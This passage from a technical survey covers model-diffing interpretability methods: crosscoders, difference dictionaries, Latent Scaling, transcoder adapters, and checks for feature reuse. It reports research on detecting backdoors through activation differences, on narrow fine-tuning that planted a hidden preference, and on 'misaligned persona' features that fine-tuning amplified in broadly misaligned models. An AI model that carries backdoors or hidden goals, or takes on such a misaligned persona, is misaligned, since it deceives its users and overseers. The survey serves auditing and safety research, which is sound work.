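The penalty and the sparsity rule determine exclusivity only indirectly, and the analyst has to choose a cut-off afterward. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead decide in advance which latents are exclusive. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its latents into one group for model A, one for model B and one shared by both. Each model's activations go through only its own group and the shared one. A latent in A's group therefore has a direction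 of exactly zero length in B, and B's reconstruction error does not affect it during training.

An ordinary crosscoder rarely learns latents that are fully exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and took the 500 latents most specific to each model. Each latent has a decoder direction for each model, and the shorter direction was still, on average, about 13% as long as the longer one for the Llama latents and about 20% as long for the Qwen latents.

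Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the dedicated design on synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts placed in an exclusive group and latents that matched no concept. They accept this trade-off for safety audits, where they consider missing a feature worse than checking a spurious one.

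On the real pair, with 131,072 latents and a budget of 200 active per token, the dedicated and ordinary crosscoders both had an EV of 0.817 and nearly identical interpretability scores. To measure exclusivity, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered both models as the models wrote responses, adding the original direction to one and the translated direction to the other. A language model rated how similar the effects were, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so 5 means the effect didn't transfer. The dedicated crosscoder's exclusive latents clustered at 5. The ordinary crosscoder's were split, with many near 1. The two designs' shared latents had almost identical scores.

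The Qwen-exclusive latents included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and narrower ones for subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. A Llama-exclusive latent represented American exceptionalism. The ordinary crosscoder found only a single, less exclusive version of the broad Party latent. In a second comparison, of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, the dedicated crosscoder found a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference the researchers had not expected.

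Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most latents in the exclusive groups do not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior, and they recommend the method as a first screen. The results also depend on the random seed. The broad Party latent appeared in all three runs with the same settings, but the American exceptionalism latent and the narrower Chinese ones each appeared in only two.

Both comparisons involved models with different architectures. The relevant case for a transferred dictionary is a base model and its fine-tuned version. When the researchers tried the design on such a pair, they found "mirror features". They connect these to the symmetric exclusive latents in the earlier Anthropic note but do not determine the cause.

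One plausible cause is that two versions of the same model differ in too few ways to use all the latents reserved for differences. Five percent of 131,072 latents is about 6,500, whether or not the models differ in that many ways. Any leftover latents can lower the error by learning common features separately for each model, which is Latent Decoupling. The norm metric can't reveal this here because the design sets one decoder vector of every exclusive latent to zero. An analyst using this design on a fine-tuned model should start with a much smaller exclusive group and run Latent Scaling on every latent in it. Latent Scaling is easier here than for different architectures because the source and target activations have the same coordinates, so it needs no translation map.

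### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

How a model was fine-tuned may affect how many exclusive latents a crosscoder finds. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it generated its own solutions and the training procedure rewarded correct final answers. They did this for Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, then for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

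Outside mathematics, reinforcement learning did less damage than supervised fine-tuning. On a test of common sense, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6 before training, 76.1 after reinforcement learning and 30.1 after supervised fine-tuning.

Shi and colleagues trained L1 crosscoders between the base model and each fine-tuned version and compared each latent's decoder lengths in the two models. In both comparisons, most latents were shared by the two models. With the supervised model, there were also many latents nearly exclusive to that model and a fair number exclusive to the base model. With the reinforcement-learning model, there were few of either. A crosscoder covering all three models, which scored each latent by each model's share of its total decoder length, showed the same pattern. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning adds many specialized features and discards old ones, while reinforcement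 learning mostly adjusts existing features.

That may be right, but the evidence for it comes from L1 crosscoders and decoder lengths, without any test for Complete Shrinkage or Latent Decoupling. Latent Decoupling produces extra latents at both ends of the scale when a model starts using old features on different text. The learning rate was also fifty times higher for supervised fine-tuning ($5\times10^{-5}$ against $10^{-6}$). If the supervised model moved further from the base model, more of its strengthened features would have crossed the threshold at which the L1 penalty removes their source direction. Training a BatchTopK crosscoder on the existing models and applying Latent Scaling could settle much of this.

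Shi and colleagues' comparison over time is less convincing. They trained a separate crosscoder at each of five points during fine-tuning and compared the 50 most exclusive latents from one point to the next. The sets overlapped heavily for supervised fine-tuning and hardly at all for reinforcement learning until late in training. They note elsewhere that latents with the same index in separately trained crosscoders need not correspond, but they describe no procedure for matching latents for this comparison. If the reinforcement-learning model has few truly exclusive latents, its top 50 may be mostly noise, which would also produce little overlap.

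They also looked for features behind the broader gains from reinforcement learning. Using questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, they ranked latents by how much more strongly the reinforcement-learning model activated them, regardless of decoder length. They kept the latents that ranked highly in all five of their non-mathematical tests, which left 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these latents to zero made the reinforcement-learning models fail on 14% to 46% of those questions, and amplifying them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56%.

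The way the questions were selected weakens these figures. The base model got every question wrong, so changing its answers could only raise its score, and switching at random to another option on a four-choice question gives the right answer a third of the time. The same bias makes any disturbance of the reinforcement-learning model look harmful. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen latents, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to the ones they found. Still, some of the gains exceed a third, and the effects carried over to two tests not used in the selection, so the latents probably matter to some extent.

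If Shi and colleagues are right, a search for exclusive latents could miss most of what reinforcement learning changed, because the relevant features already exist in the base model. An analyst studying a model trained this way should also compare how strongly each model activates the shared latents.

### Why the count of exclusive latents is too low

The L1 penalty inflates the number of exclusive latents, but a crosscoder with BatchTopK still favors shared ones. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model. Its total reduction of 1.2 is larger than that of an exclusive latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model. In terms of the training benefit $p\,a^2$ from the residual dictionary, a shared feature counts twice, so an exclusive feature has to be active on twice as many tokens, or be about 1.4 times as strong, to compete equally.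 Rare features that fine-tuning introduced are therefore the most likely to be missing.

This bias is difficult to remove. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model, so that a shared latent no longer got credit for both. The crosscoder then produced more exclusive latents, but the additional ones showed Latent Decoupling, and no more latents passed both Latent Scaling limits than before. The pressure toward shared latents apparently also keeps common features from splitting in two. *Delta-Crosscoder* tries to reduce the bias, and a difference dictionary avoids the competition.

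The count of 134 latents in the Gemma crosscoder is therefore too low for what chat training added at that layer, even though a few of them may be old directions used in a new way. The crosscoder's reconstruction error still contains much information about the chat model's behavior, so it probably includes some of the missing features. Stopping training early is likely to lower the count further. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic tests, every design learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, although dedicated groups shortened the delay.

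## Training a dictionary on the difference between two models

A crosscoder has to reconstruct everything both models represent, so most of its latents go to shared features. A difference dictionary (diff-SAE) trains on the change alone. The analyst runs both models on the same tokens, subtracts the source activation from the target activation at each token, and trains an ordinary SAE on the result:

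$$\delta = x_T - x_S, \qquad f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\delta + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\delta} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

Training minimizes $\lVert\delta-\hat{\delta}\rVert^2$ under an L1 penalty or a BatchTopK budget. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) specifies both a crosscoder and a difference dictionary for a model with 960-dimensional activations. The difference dictionary takes 960 inputs per token, compared with 1,920 for the crosscoder, and did far better than the crosscoder in the paper's backdoor test.

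### What each method trains on

The toy dictionary from earlier has latents along the first two axes and none along the third. At one token, fine-tuning raises the French feature from 2 to 5 and adds a new feature of strength 1 along the third axis, so the source activation is $(2,0,0)$ and the target activation is $(5,0,1)$. The old dictionary reconstructs the target activation as $(5,0,0)$.

- A residual dictionary trains on the error, $(0,0,1)$, which contains only the new direction.
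- A difference dictionary trains on $(3,0,1)$, which has a squared length of 10. The new direction supplies 1 of the 10.
- A crosscoder trains on both activations, whose squared lengths add up to 30. The new direction supplies 1 of the 30, and far less in a real model with many shared features at every token.

The difference always splits into two parts:

$$\delta = (\hat{x}_T - \hat{x}_S) + (e_T - e_S).$$

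The first bracket is the change that the old dictionary can express, here $(3,0,0)$. The second is the change in the old dictionary's error, here $(0,0,1)$. A residual dictionary therefore isolates what the old dictionary lacks, while a difference dictionary also captures old features that the target model uses more, less or in different places.

| Change at the token | Source | Target | Error on target | Difference |
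|---|---|---|---|---|
| French rises from 2 to 5, new direction appears | (2,0,0) | (5,0,1) | (0,0,1) | (3,0,1) |
| French rises from 2 to 5 | (2,0,0) | (5,0,0) | (0,0,0) | (3,0,0) |
| French starts to fire where it was silent | (0,0,0) | (3,0,0) | (0,0,0) | (3,0,0) |
| French falls from 5 to 2 | (5,0,0) | (2,0,0) | (0,0,0) | (−3,0,0) |
| No change, but both models use the third axis | (2,0,1) | (2,0,1) | (0,0,1) | (0,0,0) |

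The unchanged token shows the main advantage of subtraction, which is that the third axis cancels. A residual dictionary would learn that axis there, and the analyst would need a source twin to find out that it isn't new.

Subtraction also discards a feature's original strength. A French feature that rises from 2 to 5 gives the same difference as one that rises from 0 to 3, so the dictionary can't distinguish them. Latent strengths can't be negative, so a weakened feature needs its own latent pointing the opposite way. If the French feature weakened, that latent's top examples will still be French text, and a reader may conclude that fine-tuning made the model more responsive to French.

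The dictionary can also blend a new direction into an old one. If the French feature always rises by 3 when the new feature appears, a single latent along $(3,0,1)/\sqrt{10}$ reconstructs both changes. Its cosine similarity with the old French direction is 0.95, so a comparison with the old dictionary would match it to the French feature. A residual dictionary avoids this problem here because the error it is trained on doesn't contain the French part.

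### Training choices

Subtracting two large, similar vectors magnifies rounding errors. Many pipelines store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128. A change of 0.2 in a coordinate near 100 can therefore be rounded to 0 or 0.5. It is safer to run both models in 32-bit precision and compress only the difference.

**The average difference.** The decoder bias $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ absorbs any shift that is the same at every token, so an analyst who reads only the latents will miss it. After narrow fine-tuning, that shift can be the most informative part of the difference. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averaged the difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then used two standard tools to find the tokens this average promotes. For a Qwen model that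 had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences, those tokens included "cat" and "kitty". The paper covered 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. A language-model agent given the promoted tokens, plus text generated while adding the average difference to the model, identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

This takes minutes and needs no dictionary, so it should come first. The same paper attributes the shift to overfitting on training data with a single theme, and found that mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the shift. It warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for chat tuning. A method that works on one may therefore have been tested on an unusually easy case.

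In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, the average length of the difference grew from about 18 at layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B to more than 320 at layer 38. The same sparsity penalty would have very different effects at those two layers, so the study divided each layer's differences by their average length before training. Its 24 difference dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, had relative errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on held-out text, with the highest errors in late layers. Squaring these errors gives the unexplained share of the squared length, roughly 12% to 43%. Part of this error could come from a shortage of data, since the dictionaries were trained on only 2,000 prompts.

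**Sparsity.** BatchTopK seems a better fit than TopK, because fine-tuning may barely change the activations at most tokens, and BatchTopK can assign more active latents to the tokens that changed.

### Comparing three dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B

In June 2025, researchers compared the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B with two simpler dictionaries at the same layer: an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model alone and a difference dictionary. They applied Latent Scaling to all three and counted a latent as chat-specific if its source-to-target ratio was at most 0.3. Both simpler dictionaries had many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder.

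The chat-specific latents of the two simpler dictionaries also fired about as often as their other latents, without the crosscoder's artefact of firing more often. This makes the two dictionaries more promising for rare behaviors.

The larger count doesn't mean these dictionaries contain proportionally more new features, because a dictionary trained only on the difference between the two models can split one change among several latents.

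The smallest difference dictionary had an expansion factor of 1, or 2,304 latents, as many as the activation has dimensions. With 100 latents active per token, it still had an EV of 76%, against 82% for the larger one. It also recovered most of the behavioral gap between the two models, so the advantage did not come only from having more latents.

An SAE trained on the target chat model can miss old directions that the model reuses. Suppose the second axis fires at strength 2 on 60 tokens from requests for help in both models, and after fine-tuning also on 40 tokens from refusals. The chat SAE will probably have one latent for all 100 tokens. The source model has the feature on 60 of them, so the ratio is 0.6 and the latent looks shared. A difference dictionary trains on a nonzero vector only at the 40 refusal tokens, where the source model has nothing along that axis. Its ratio is therefore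 0, which reveals the change even though the direction is old.

The same researchers also applied Latent Scaling to an SAE trained on the base model, running it on the chat model's activations. The latents that looked chat-specific were not interpretable. They suggest possible causes including interference from template tokens, too large a gap between the two models, and a base SAE that was too small or poorly trained. OpenAI researchers had more success with a similar approach on models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad advice. According to *Delta-Crosscoder*, they ranked an SAE's latents by the change in activation between the two models and then searched about the top 1,000. A transferred dictionary can evidently reveal an old feature that fine-tuning strengthened, but the failure on the Gemma chat model suggests that it is a poor guide to the full range of changes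 from chat tuning.

### Differences that do not affect behavior

The difference dictionary had a lower explained variance than the chat SAE (82% versus 91%), yet it captured more of what makes the chat model behave differently. The researchers take this as a hint that part of the activation difference is noise that doesn't affect behavior, and that the dictionary ignores this noise.

That may be true, but the two percentages are fractions of different variances. If the chat model's activations have a variance of 100 and the differences have a variance of 10, the chat SAE leaves 9 unexplained and the difference dictionary leaves 1.8. The difference dictionary would then be more accurate in absolute terms, which could explain its better behavioral score even if none of the difference were noise.

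There are still good reasons to expect irrelevant differences:

- **General scaling.** Minder and colleagues observed larger activation norms in the chat model than in the base model. If every activation grew by 10%, the difference would contain a faint copy of every old feature, and the dictionary would spend latents on all of them. The analyst can fit the best single multiple of $x_S$ to $x_T$ and subtract that multiple instead of $x_S$ itself. A feature that kept its old strength would then show up as slightly weakened, so it is best to check both versions.
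- **Confusion in the source model.** The base model's strange activations at template markers make the difference large there, even if the chat model does something simple.
- **Drift.** Training can move activations in directions that later layers barely use.

To help account for drift, the analyst can fine-tune a control model from the source model on neutral text for the same number of steps, then train a difference dictionary on the source and control models too. Latents that appear in both dictionaries probably reflect fine-tuning in general.

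Comparing a model with itself is a much weaker control. *Delta-Crosscoder* ran its method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no exclusive latents. All non-shared latents had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means the decoder vectors are equally long in both models. This rules out one kind of hallucinated finding. But the test can't show whether the method mistakes drift for a feature, because identical models have a difference of exactly zero on the same text.

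### Finding the latents behind a changed prediction

Another way to deal with noise is to start from the model's output. In a two-week project in 2025, researchers trained a BatchTopK difference dictionary with about 18,000 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They then looked for the latents that mattered at particular tokens:

1. Run both models on a conversation and find a position where their next-token predictions differ sharply. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.
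2. For each latent, calculate how the divergence would change if a small amount of its decoder direction were added to the base model's activation at layer 13:

$$a_j = \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\lambda, d_j)\,\Vert\,p_T\big)\right|_{\lambda=0}.$$

3. Select the latent with the most negative $a_j$, since adding it brings the base model closest to the chat model.

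In one example, the chat model's reply to an inappropriate request for a translation contained the word "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model carried out the request in 92% of samples when it continued from the quotation mark, but in 71% when it continued from "you". Adding the selected latent's direction made the base model predict "you" with a probability of 0.9 and halved the divergence. The latent had therefore helped produce a word that makes refusal more likely, which would be hard to guess from the texts on which it fires.

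The researchers also ran the analysis in the other direction, starting from a latent. They collected the high-divergence tokens where it ranked in the top three and listed the words that the chat model had made more or less likely there. One latent seemed to suppress the word "concerns". They tested this on a hybrid of the base model's first 13 layers and the chat model's remaining layers. After a greeting that offered help "with any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, and adding the latent cut this to 2%. Other latents controlled role-play and expressions of uncertainty.

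The derivative $a_j$ measures how sensitive the divergence is to a tiny change in the latent, but not how strongly the latent fires at that token. A latent with $a_j=-0.2$ that does not fire there explains nothing, while one with $a_j=-0.05$ and strength 10 would reduce the divergence by about 0.5 if the effect stayed linear. Multiplying by $f_j$ therefore gives a better ranking for explaining a particular prediction. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they chose the examples by hand. The method also finds only latents that affect next-token predictions soon enough to show up in the divergence. A feature that stores information for use many sentences later could have a score near zero.

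### Adding the difference to a crosscoder

The two training objectives are closely related. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be a crosscoder's errors on the two models. The error of its implied difference is

$$\lVert\varepsilon_T-\varepsilon_S\rVert^2 = \lVert\varepsilon_S\rVert^2 + \lVert\varepsilon_T\rVert^2 - 2\,\varepsilon_S\cdot\varepsilon_T.$$

An ordinary crosscoder minimizes the first two terms on the right. The third term lowers the loss when the dictionary makes the same error on both models. Shared errors are acceptable when only the change between the models matters, and accepting them frees latents for features that differ.

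*Delta-Crosscoder* minimizes both the ordinary loss and a loss on the difference between the two models. It reserves 20% of its latents for shared features and excludes them from the difference loss, so only the other 80% can explain a change. The shared group gets a larger activation budget. The training data contained about 200 million tokens. About 20 million of these came from random prompts with responses by one model or the other, and both models processed every response. The idea is that text on which the two models would behave differently should bring out differences in their activations, even if nobody knows what the fine-tuning was for.

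The extra objective reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, with explained variance (EV) typically within 1 to 2 percentage points of an ordinary crosscoder's. Unlike a difference dictionary, this design keeps a separate decoder direction for each model, so a feature that rises from 2 to 5 can still look different from a new one. However, it has more hyperparameters to set, including the weight of the difference loss, the size of the shared group and the two budgets.

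### Transcoder adapters

A difference dictionary at one layer shows the accumulated effect of all earlier changes but not where they happened. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the changed computation directly. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that reads the input of an MLP step and predicts its output. At any layer, the change in the MLP's output has two causes:

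$$\mathrm{MLP}_T(x_T)-\mathrm{MLP}_S(x_S) = \big[\mathrm{MLP}_T(x_T)-\mathrm{MLP}_S(x_T)\big] + \big[\mathrm{MLP}_S(x_T)-\mathrm{MLP}_S(x_S)\big].$$

The first bracket comes from the MLP's new weights. The second is the change in the old MLP's output caused by earlier layers changing its input. A transcoder adapter $A$ learns only the first, so that $\mathrm{MLP}_S(x) + A(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_T(x)$.

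Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version fine-tuned to imitate a larger model's long chains of reasoning. They took the reasoning model, put the old MLPs back in all 28 layers, and added an adapter with 8,192 latents to each. Everything stayed frozen except the adapters. They trained on 50,000 reasoning transcripts (about 380 million tokens) with the loss

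$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(y, \hat{y}) + \sum_\ell \frac{\lVert\hat{h}_\ell-h_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bridge}} + \lambda\sum_{\ell,i} a_i^\ell\,\lVert d_i^\ell\rVert.$$

The first term compares the next-token predictions of the reasoning model ($y$) with those of the rebuilt model ($\hat{y}$). The second compares their residual streams at each layer. For the bridging loss, they run one model up to a randomly chosen layer, pass its activation to the other model's remaining layers, and compare the resulting prediction with the reasoning model's, in both directions. Without this term, the residual streams still matched well, but mixing layers from the two models made predictions much worse. The last term is the usual L1 penalty.

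The adapters used 0.1 to 10 active latents per token and layer to represent the change, while dictionaries that reconstruct the full computation typically use 20 to 200. The table shows the share of tokens where each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's.

| Model | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the old MLPs | 28.5% |
| With the sparsest adapters (L0 of 0.1) | 13.6% |
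| With the densest adapters (L0 of 10) | 9.2% |
| With the MLPs fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 latents from the adapters with an L0 of 1.4, using the text that activated them most strongly and the tokens they promoted. It classified about 48% as general language, 37% as technical content in mathematics, science and code, and only 8.6% as behaviors typical of reasoning models. Hu and colleagues suggest, based on this rough measure, that reasoning training mostly increased knowledge of the subject matter.

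The evidence for that is fairly weak. All the example texts were transcripts about mathematics, code and science, so a latent with a broader role could easily look technical. The count also gives every latent equal weight, regardless of how much it affects the output.

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words such as "wait", and a small group of hesitation latents can strongly affect how often they do. Hu and colleagues found 4,812 latents that strongly promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 that fire at fixed positions in the chat template. Together they make up about 2.4% of the adapter latents. Removing both groups cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Adding only these latents to the reasoning model with the old MLPs raised the rate from almost zero to 8.2. Random sets of up to 50,000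 latents had smaller effects.

In a trace of one "wait" back through the network, the hesitation latents depended mainly on the template latents and on the words of the text as the old MLPs processed them. The answer the model had just proposed contributed almost nothing, and no latent seemed to be checking it. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned a new response to representations that the source model already had. So an adapter latent, though new computation by construction, may read from and write to old directions. To find features that a transferred dictionary lacks, the analyst still has to compare the latent's output direction with the old dictionary.

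The adapters capture only changes in the MLPs. In the table, the new attention layers and embeddings alone reduced disagreement from 39.2% to 28.5%, and no latent explains that reduction. With the adapters used for the analysis, the rebuilt model also broke down into repetitive text in about 8% of benchmark responses, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model. The study covers a single pair of fairly small models, and the fine-tuned one learned by imitation, so the results may not carry over to models trained with reinforcement learning.

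### Choosing a method

The choice depends on which activations the analyst has and on the purpose of the work.

| Situation or aim | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List what fine-tuning changed, with both models available | Difference dictionary | Shared features cancel, and old features used differently remain |
| Repair the old dictionary and keep its labels | Residual dictionary | It adds latents without moving the old ones |
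| Compare a feature's strength in each model | BatchTopK crosscoder | It has a separate decoder direction for each model |
| Narrow fine-tuning | Average difference, then a difference dictionary or Delta-Crosscoder | The average alone may reveal the topic |
| Models with different architectures | Crosscoder with dedicated groups | Coordinates don't correspond, so subtraction is meaningless |
| Locate the layers where computation changed | Transcoder adapters | Each latent belongs to one MLP |

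Subtracting one model's activations from the other's requires two vectors for the same token, at the same layer and in the same coordinates. A base model and its fine-tuned version normally provide these, but two independently trained models don't, even if their activations have the same number of dimensions. A crosscoder only requires running both models on the same text, because it learns separate directions for each model. If the models split text into tokens differently, the analyst also has to align the tokens before training.

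A difference dictionary is poorly suited to repairing a transferred dictionary because its latents describe a change and can't reconstruct the target's activation by themselves. Monitoring the target model with it also requires running the source model, which roughly doubles the compute. A residual dictionary takes only the target's activation as input, so it can run with the old dictionary for little extra compute. It also still works if the source model is unavailable, although nobody could then tell which of its latents came from fine-tuning.

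Analysts can also continue training the source dictionary and track how its latents change. In an early report from Anthropic, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced the fine-tuning text and the fine-tuned model in separate stages to distinguish the effect of new text from the effect of a changed model. Every latent keeps its index, so matching is easy and no separate twin is needed to see what changed. However, this method finds new features only if existing latents turn into them, and a latent that changes halfway into a new feature is hard to label.

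## Separating new features from reused, rescaled and spurious ones

Residual dictionaries, crosscoders and difference dictionaries all produce lists of candidates. Some candidates are directions that fine-tuning created. Others are old directions that now fire on different text (reused) or at a different strength (rescaled), and some are accidents of the text or of one training run (spurious). An analyst can reach a verdict on each candidate with five checks, starting with those that need the least compute:

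1. Match the candidate to the nearest latents of the source dictionary.
2. Look for it in the source model's activations.
3. Measure how much of it the source dictionary already reconstructs.
4. Find out whether the text or the model produced it.
5. Train the dictionary again with another random seed.

### Check 1: the nearest old latents

The analyst computes the cosine similarity between the candidate's decoder direction and that of every source latent. Reused and rescaled features both have old directions, so after a close match the analyst also has to compare the tokens on which the candidate and the matching latent fire. For the matching latent, these should be the tokens on which it fires in the source model, since fine-tuning may have changed where it fires.

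| Direction | Tokens | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Close to an old latent | Mostly the same | Old feature, perhaps rescaled |
| Close to an old latent | Different | Old direction reused |
| Far from every old latent | Mostly the same as some old latent's | The concept's direction moved, or the candidate covers a part that the old latent missed |
| Far from every old latent | Unlike any old latent's | Possibly new |

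A candidate with no close match may still be a combination of several old latents, like the diagonal in the toy example. Non-negative least squares tests for this by finding the weighted sum of old directions, with no negative weights, that best fits the candidate. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied it to refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They defined the refusal direction as the chat model's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. They then ran a base-model SAE on the chat model, ranked its latents by how much more strongly they fired on harmful instructions, and fitted the refusal direction with the top ones. The fit had a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the refusal direction using eight latents and 0.51 using 64. When they ranked latents by activity in the base model instead, 64 latents reached only 0.34. Only five of those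 64 were also in the chat model's list.

When Galichin and colleagues removed the fitted direction from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 1.0 to about 0.1, the same drop as when they removed the true refusal direction. Removing the direction fitted from the base model's list lowered the share only to about 0.7. They conclude that chat training built refusal by changing when existing features fire.

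This supports partial reuse. A cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about 26% of the direction's squared length, and the rest could belong to old latents outside the top 64 or to a direction that the base dictionary lacks. The input format may also explain some of the difference between the two lists, because the chat activations came from the last token of the chat template and the base activations came from a line break after the instruction.

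An analyst who runs this fit on a candidate should also run it on random directions, using the same number of latents, because enough latents can partly fit any direction.

### Check 2: the source model's activations

Latent Scaling covers only the tokens where the candidate fires, so detecting reuse also requires searching other text. The analyst subtracts the average activation from the source model's activations on a few million varied tokens, projects the results onto the candidate's direction, and reads the tokens with the largest projections. If those tokens share a theme, the source model probably uses the direction already. Random directions provide the baseline, since every direction overlaps a little with some real feature. This procedure is inferred from the limits of Latent Scaling and needs testing on planted features before anyone relies on it.

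The source model might use the feature in text where it would be described differently, so the search should cover that text too. In 2025, researchers trained a modified crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, giving each concept three linked latents. One fires in both models, one only in the base model and one only in the chat model. All three use the same pair of decoder directions, so a concept can fire on different tokens in the two models without a second dictionary entry. A search limited to conversations would have missed the base model's use of two refusal concepts. One fired when the chat model refused a user's request, and its strongest base-only examples were refusals in question-and-answer text. The other fired in the base model on legal and medical disclaimers.

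The researchers found no concept that was entirely new in the chat model. Each chat-only latent had a shared partner that fired on more tokens than it did. But the training penalty favored shared firing, so this is weak evidence that chat training creates no new features.

The same researchers noticed that the exclusive latents of an ordinary crosscoder were of similar kinds for the base and chat models, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen earlier. To test one explanation, they fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on text ending in "blue" or "green". One copy learned the correct endings, and the other learned endings with the colors swapped half the time. A crosscoder trained on the two copies had an exclusive latent for each. Both latents promoted "blue" and "green", and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Fine-tuning had only changed how often two existing features occurred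 together. Before calling a target-exclusive latent new, the analyst should therefore look for a near-duplicate among the source-exclusive ones.

### Check 3: what the old dictionary misses

The source dictionary can reconstruct a direction correctly even when none of its latents corresponds to that direction. The next test, which is proposed and not yet established, measures this directly. The closest published work is *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, which splits activations into the same two parts and trains a detector on each.

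Let the candidate have strength $f$ and direction $d$, and let the source dictionary split the target activation into $x_T = \hat{x} + e$. The analyst projects both parts onto $d$ and fits each projection as a multiple of $f$ plus a constant, using tokens where the candidate fires and tokens where it doesn't:

$$s_{\hat{x}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,\ d\cdot\hat{x})}{\lVert d\rVert^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad s_e = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,\ d\cdot e)}{\lVert d\rVert^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad m = \frac{s_e}{s_{\hat{x}}+s_e}.$$

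Because $\hat{x}$ and $e$ add up to $x_T$, the two slopes add up to the slope for the whole activation. The ratio $m$ is therefore the share of the candidate that the source dictionary misses. In the toy example, where the old latents lie along the first two axes:

| Candidate | Projection of $\hat{x}$ | Projection of $e$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal on the third axis, strength 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
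| Refusal on the reused second axis, strength 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal feature, strength 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reused second axis, reconstruction 10% too small | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| French weakened to 0.8, below the threshold of 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The last row shows why this check is not enough on its own. The dictionary completely misses the weakened French feature, even though its direction existed before fine-tuning. Check 1 detects this because the candidate's direction matches the French latent's.

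The regression should predict the two projections from $f$, rather than $f$ from the projections. In the fourth row, the small copy of the feature in the error would predict $f$ perfectly, just as it can mislead a probe, so the candidate would look missing even though the dictionary captures nine tenths of it.

In practice, $m$ will rarely be close to 0 or 1. For example, if refusals usually occur together with an old feature whose direction overlaps with $d$, that feature raises $s_{\hat{x}}$ even though the dictionary has no refusal latent. The analyst can set the scale by measuring $m$ for old latents that the dictionary has and for random directions planted in the target's activations. If $m$ averages 0.1 for the old latents and 0.8 for the planted directions, the dictionary mostly misses a candidate with $m = 0.7$. The ratio $m$ is meaningless when the two slopes nearly cancel, which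 can happen for a difference-dictionary latent that represents a weakened feature.

The size of the error matters when judging claims that an old dictionary is good enough. Galichin and colleagues collected web tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, the base SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. They take any value below 1 as evidence that the SAE captures patterns specific to the chat model. That is reasonable, but an error this large could contain much of what changed. Computing $m$ for individual candidates would show whether it does.

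### Finding reused features with the old dictionary alone

If the important changes are old features firing more strongly, the transferred dictionary can find them without new training. "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" (OpenAI, 2025) did this for broadly misaligned models, using an SAE trained only on pretraining text. It ranked the SAE's latents by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning, then kept those with a strong causal effect on the misaligned behavior. The resulting "misaligned persona" features already existed in the base model, and fine-tuning amplified them.

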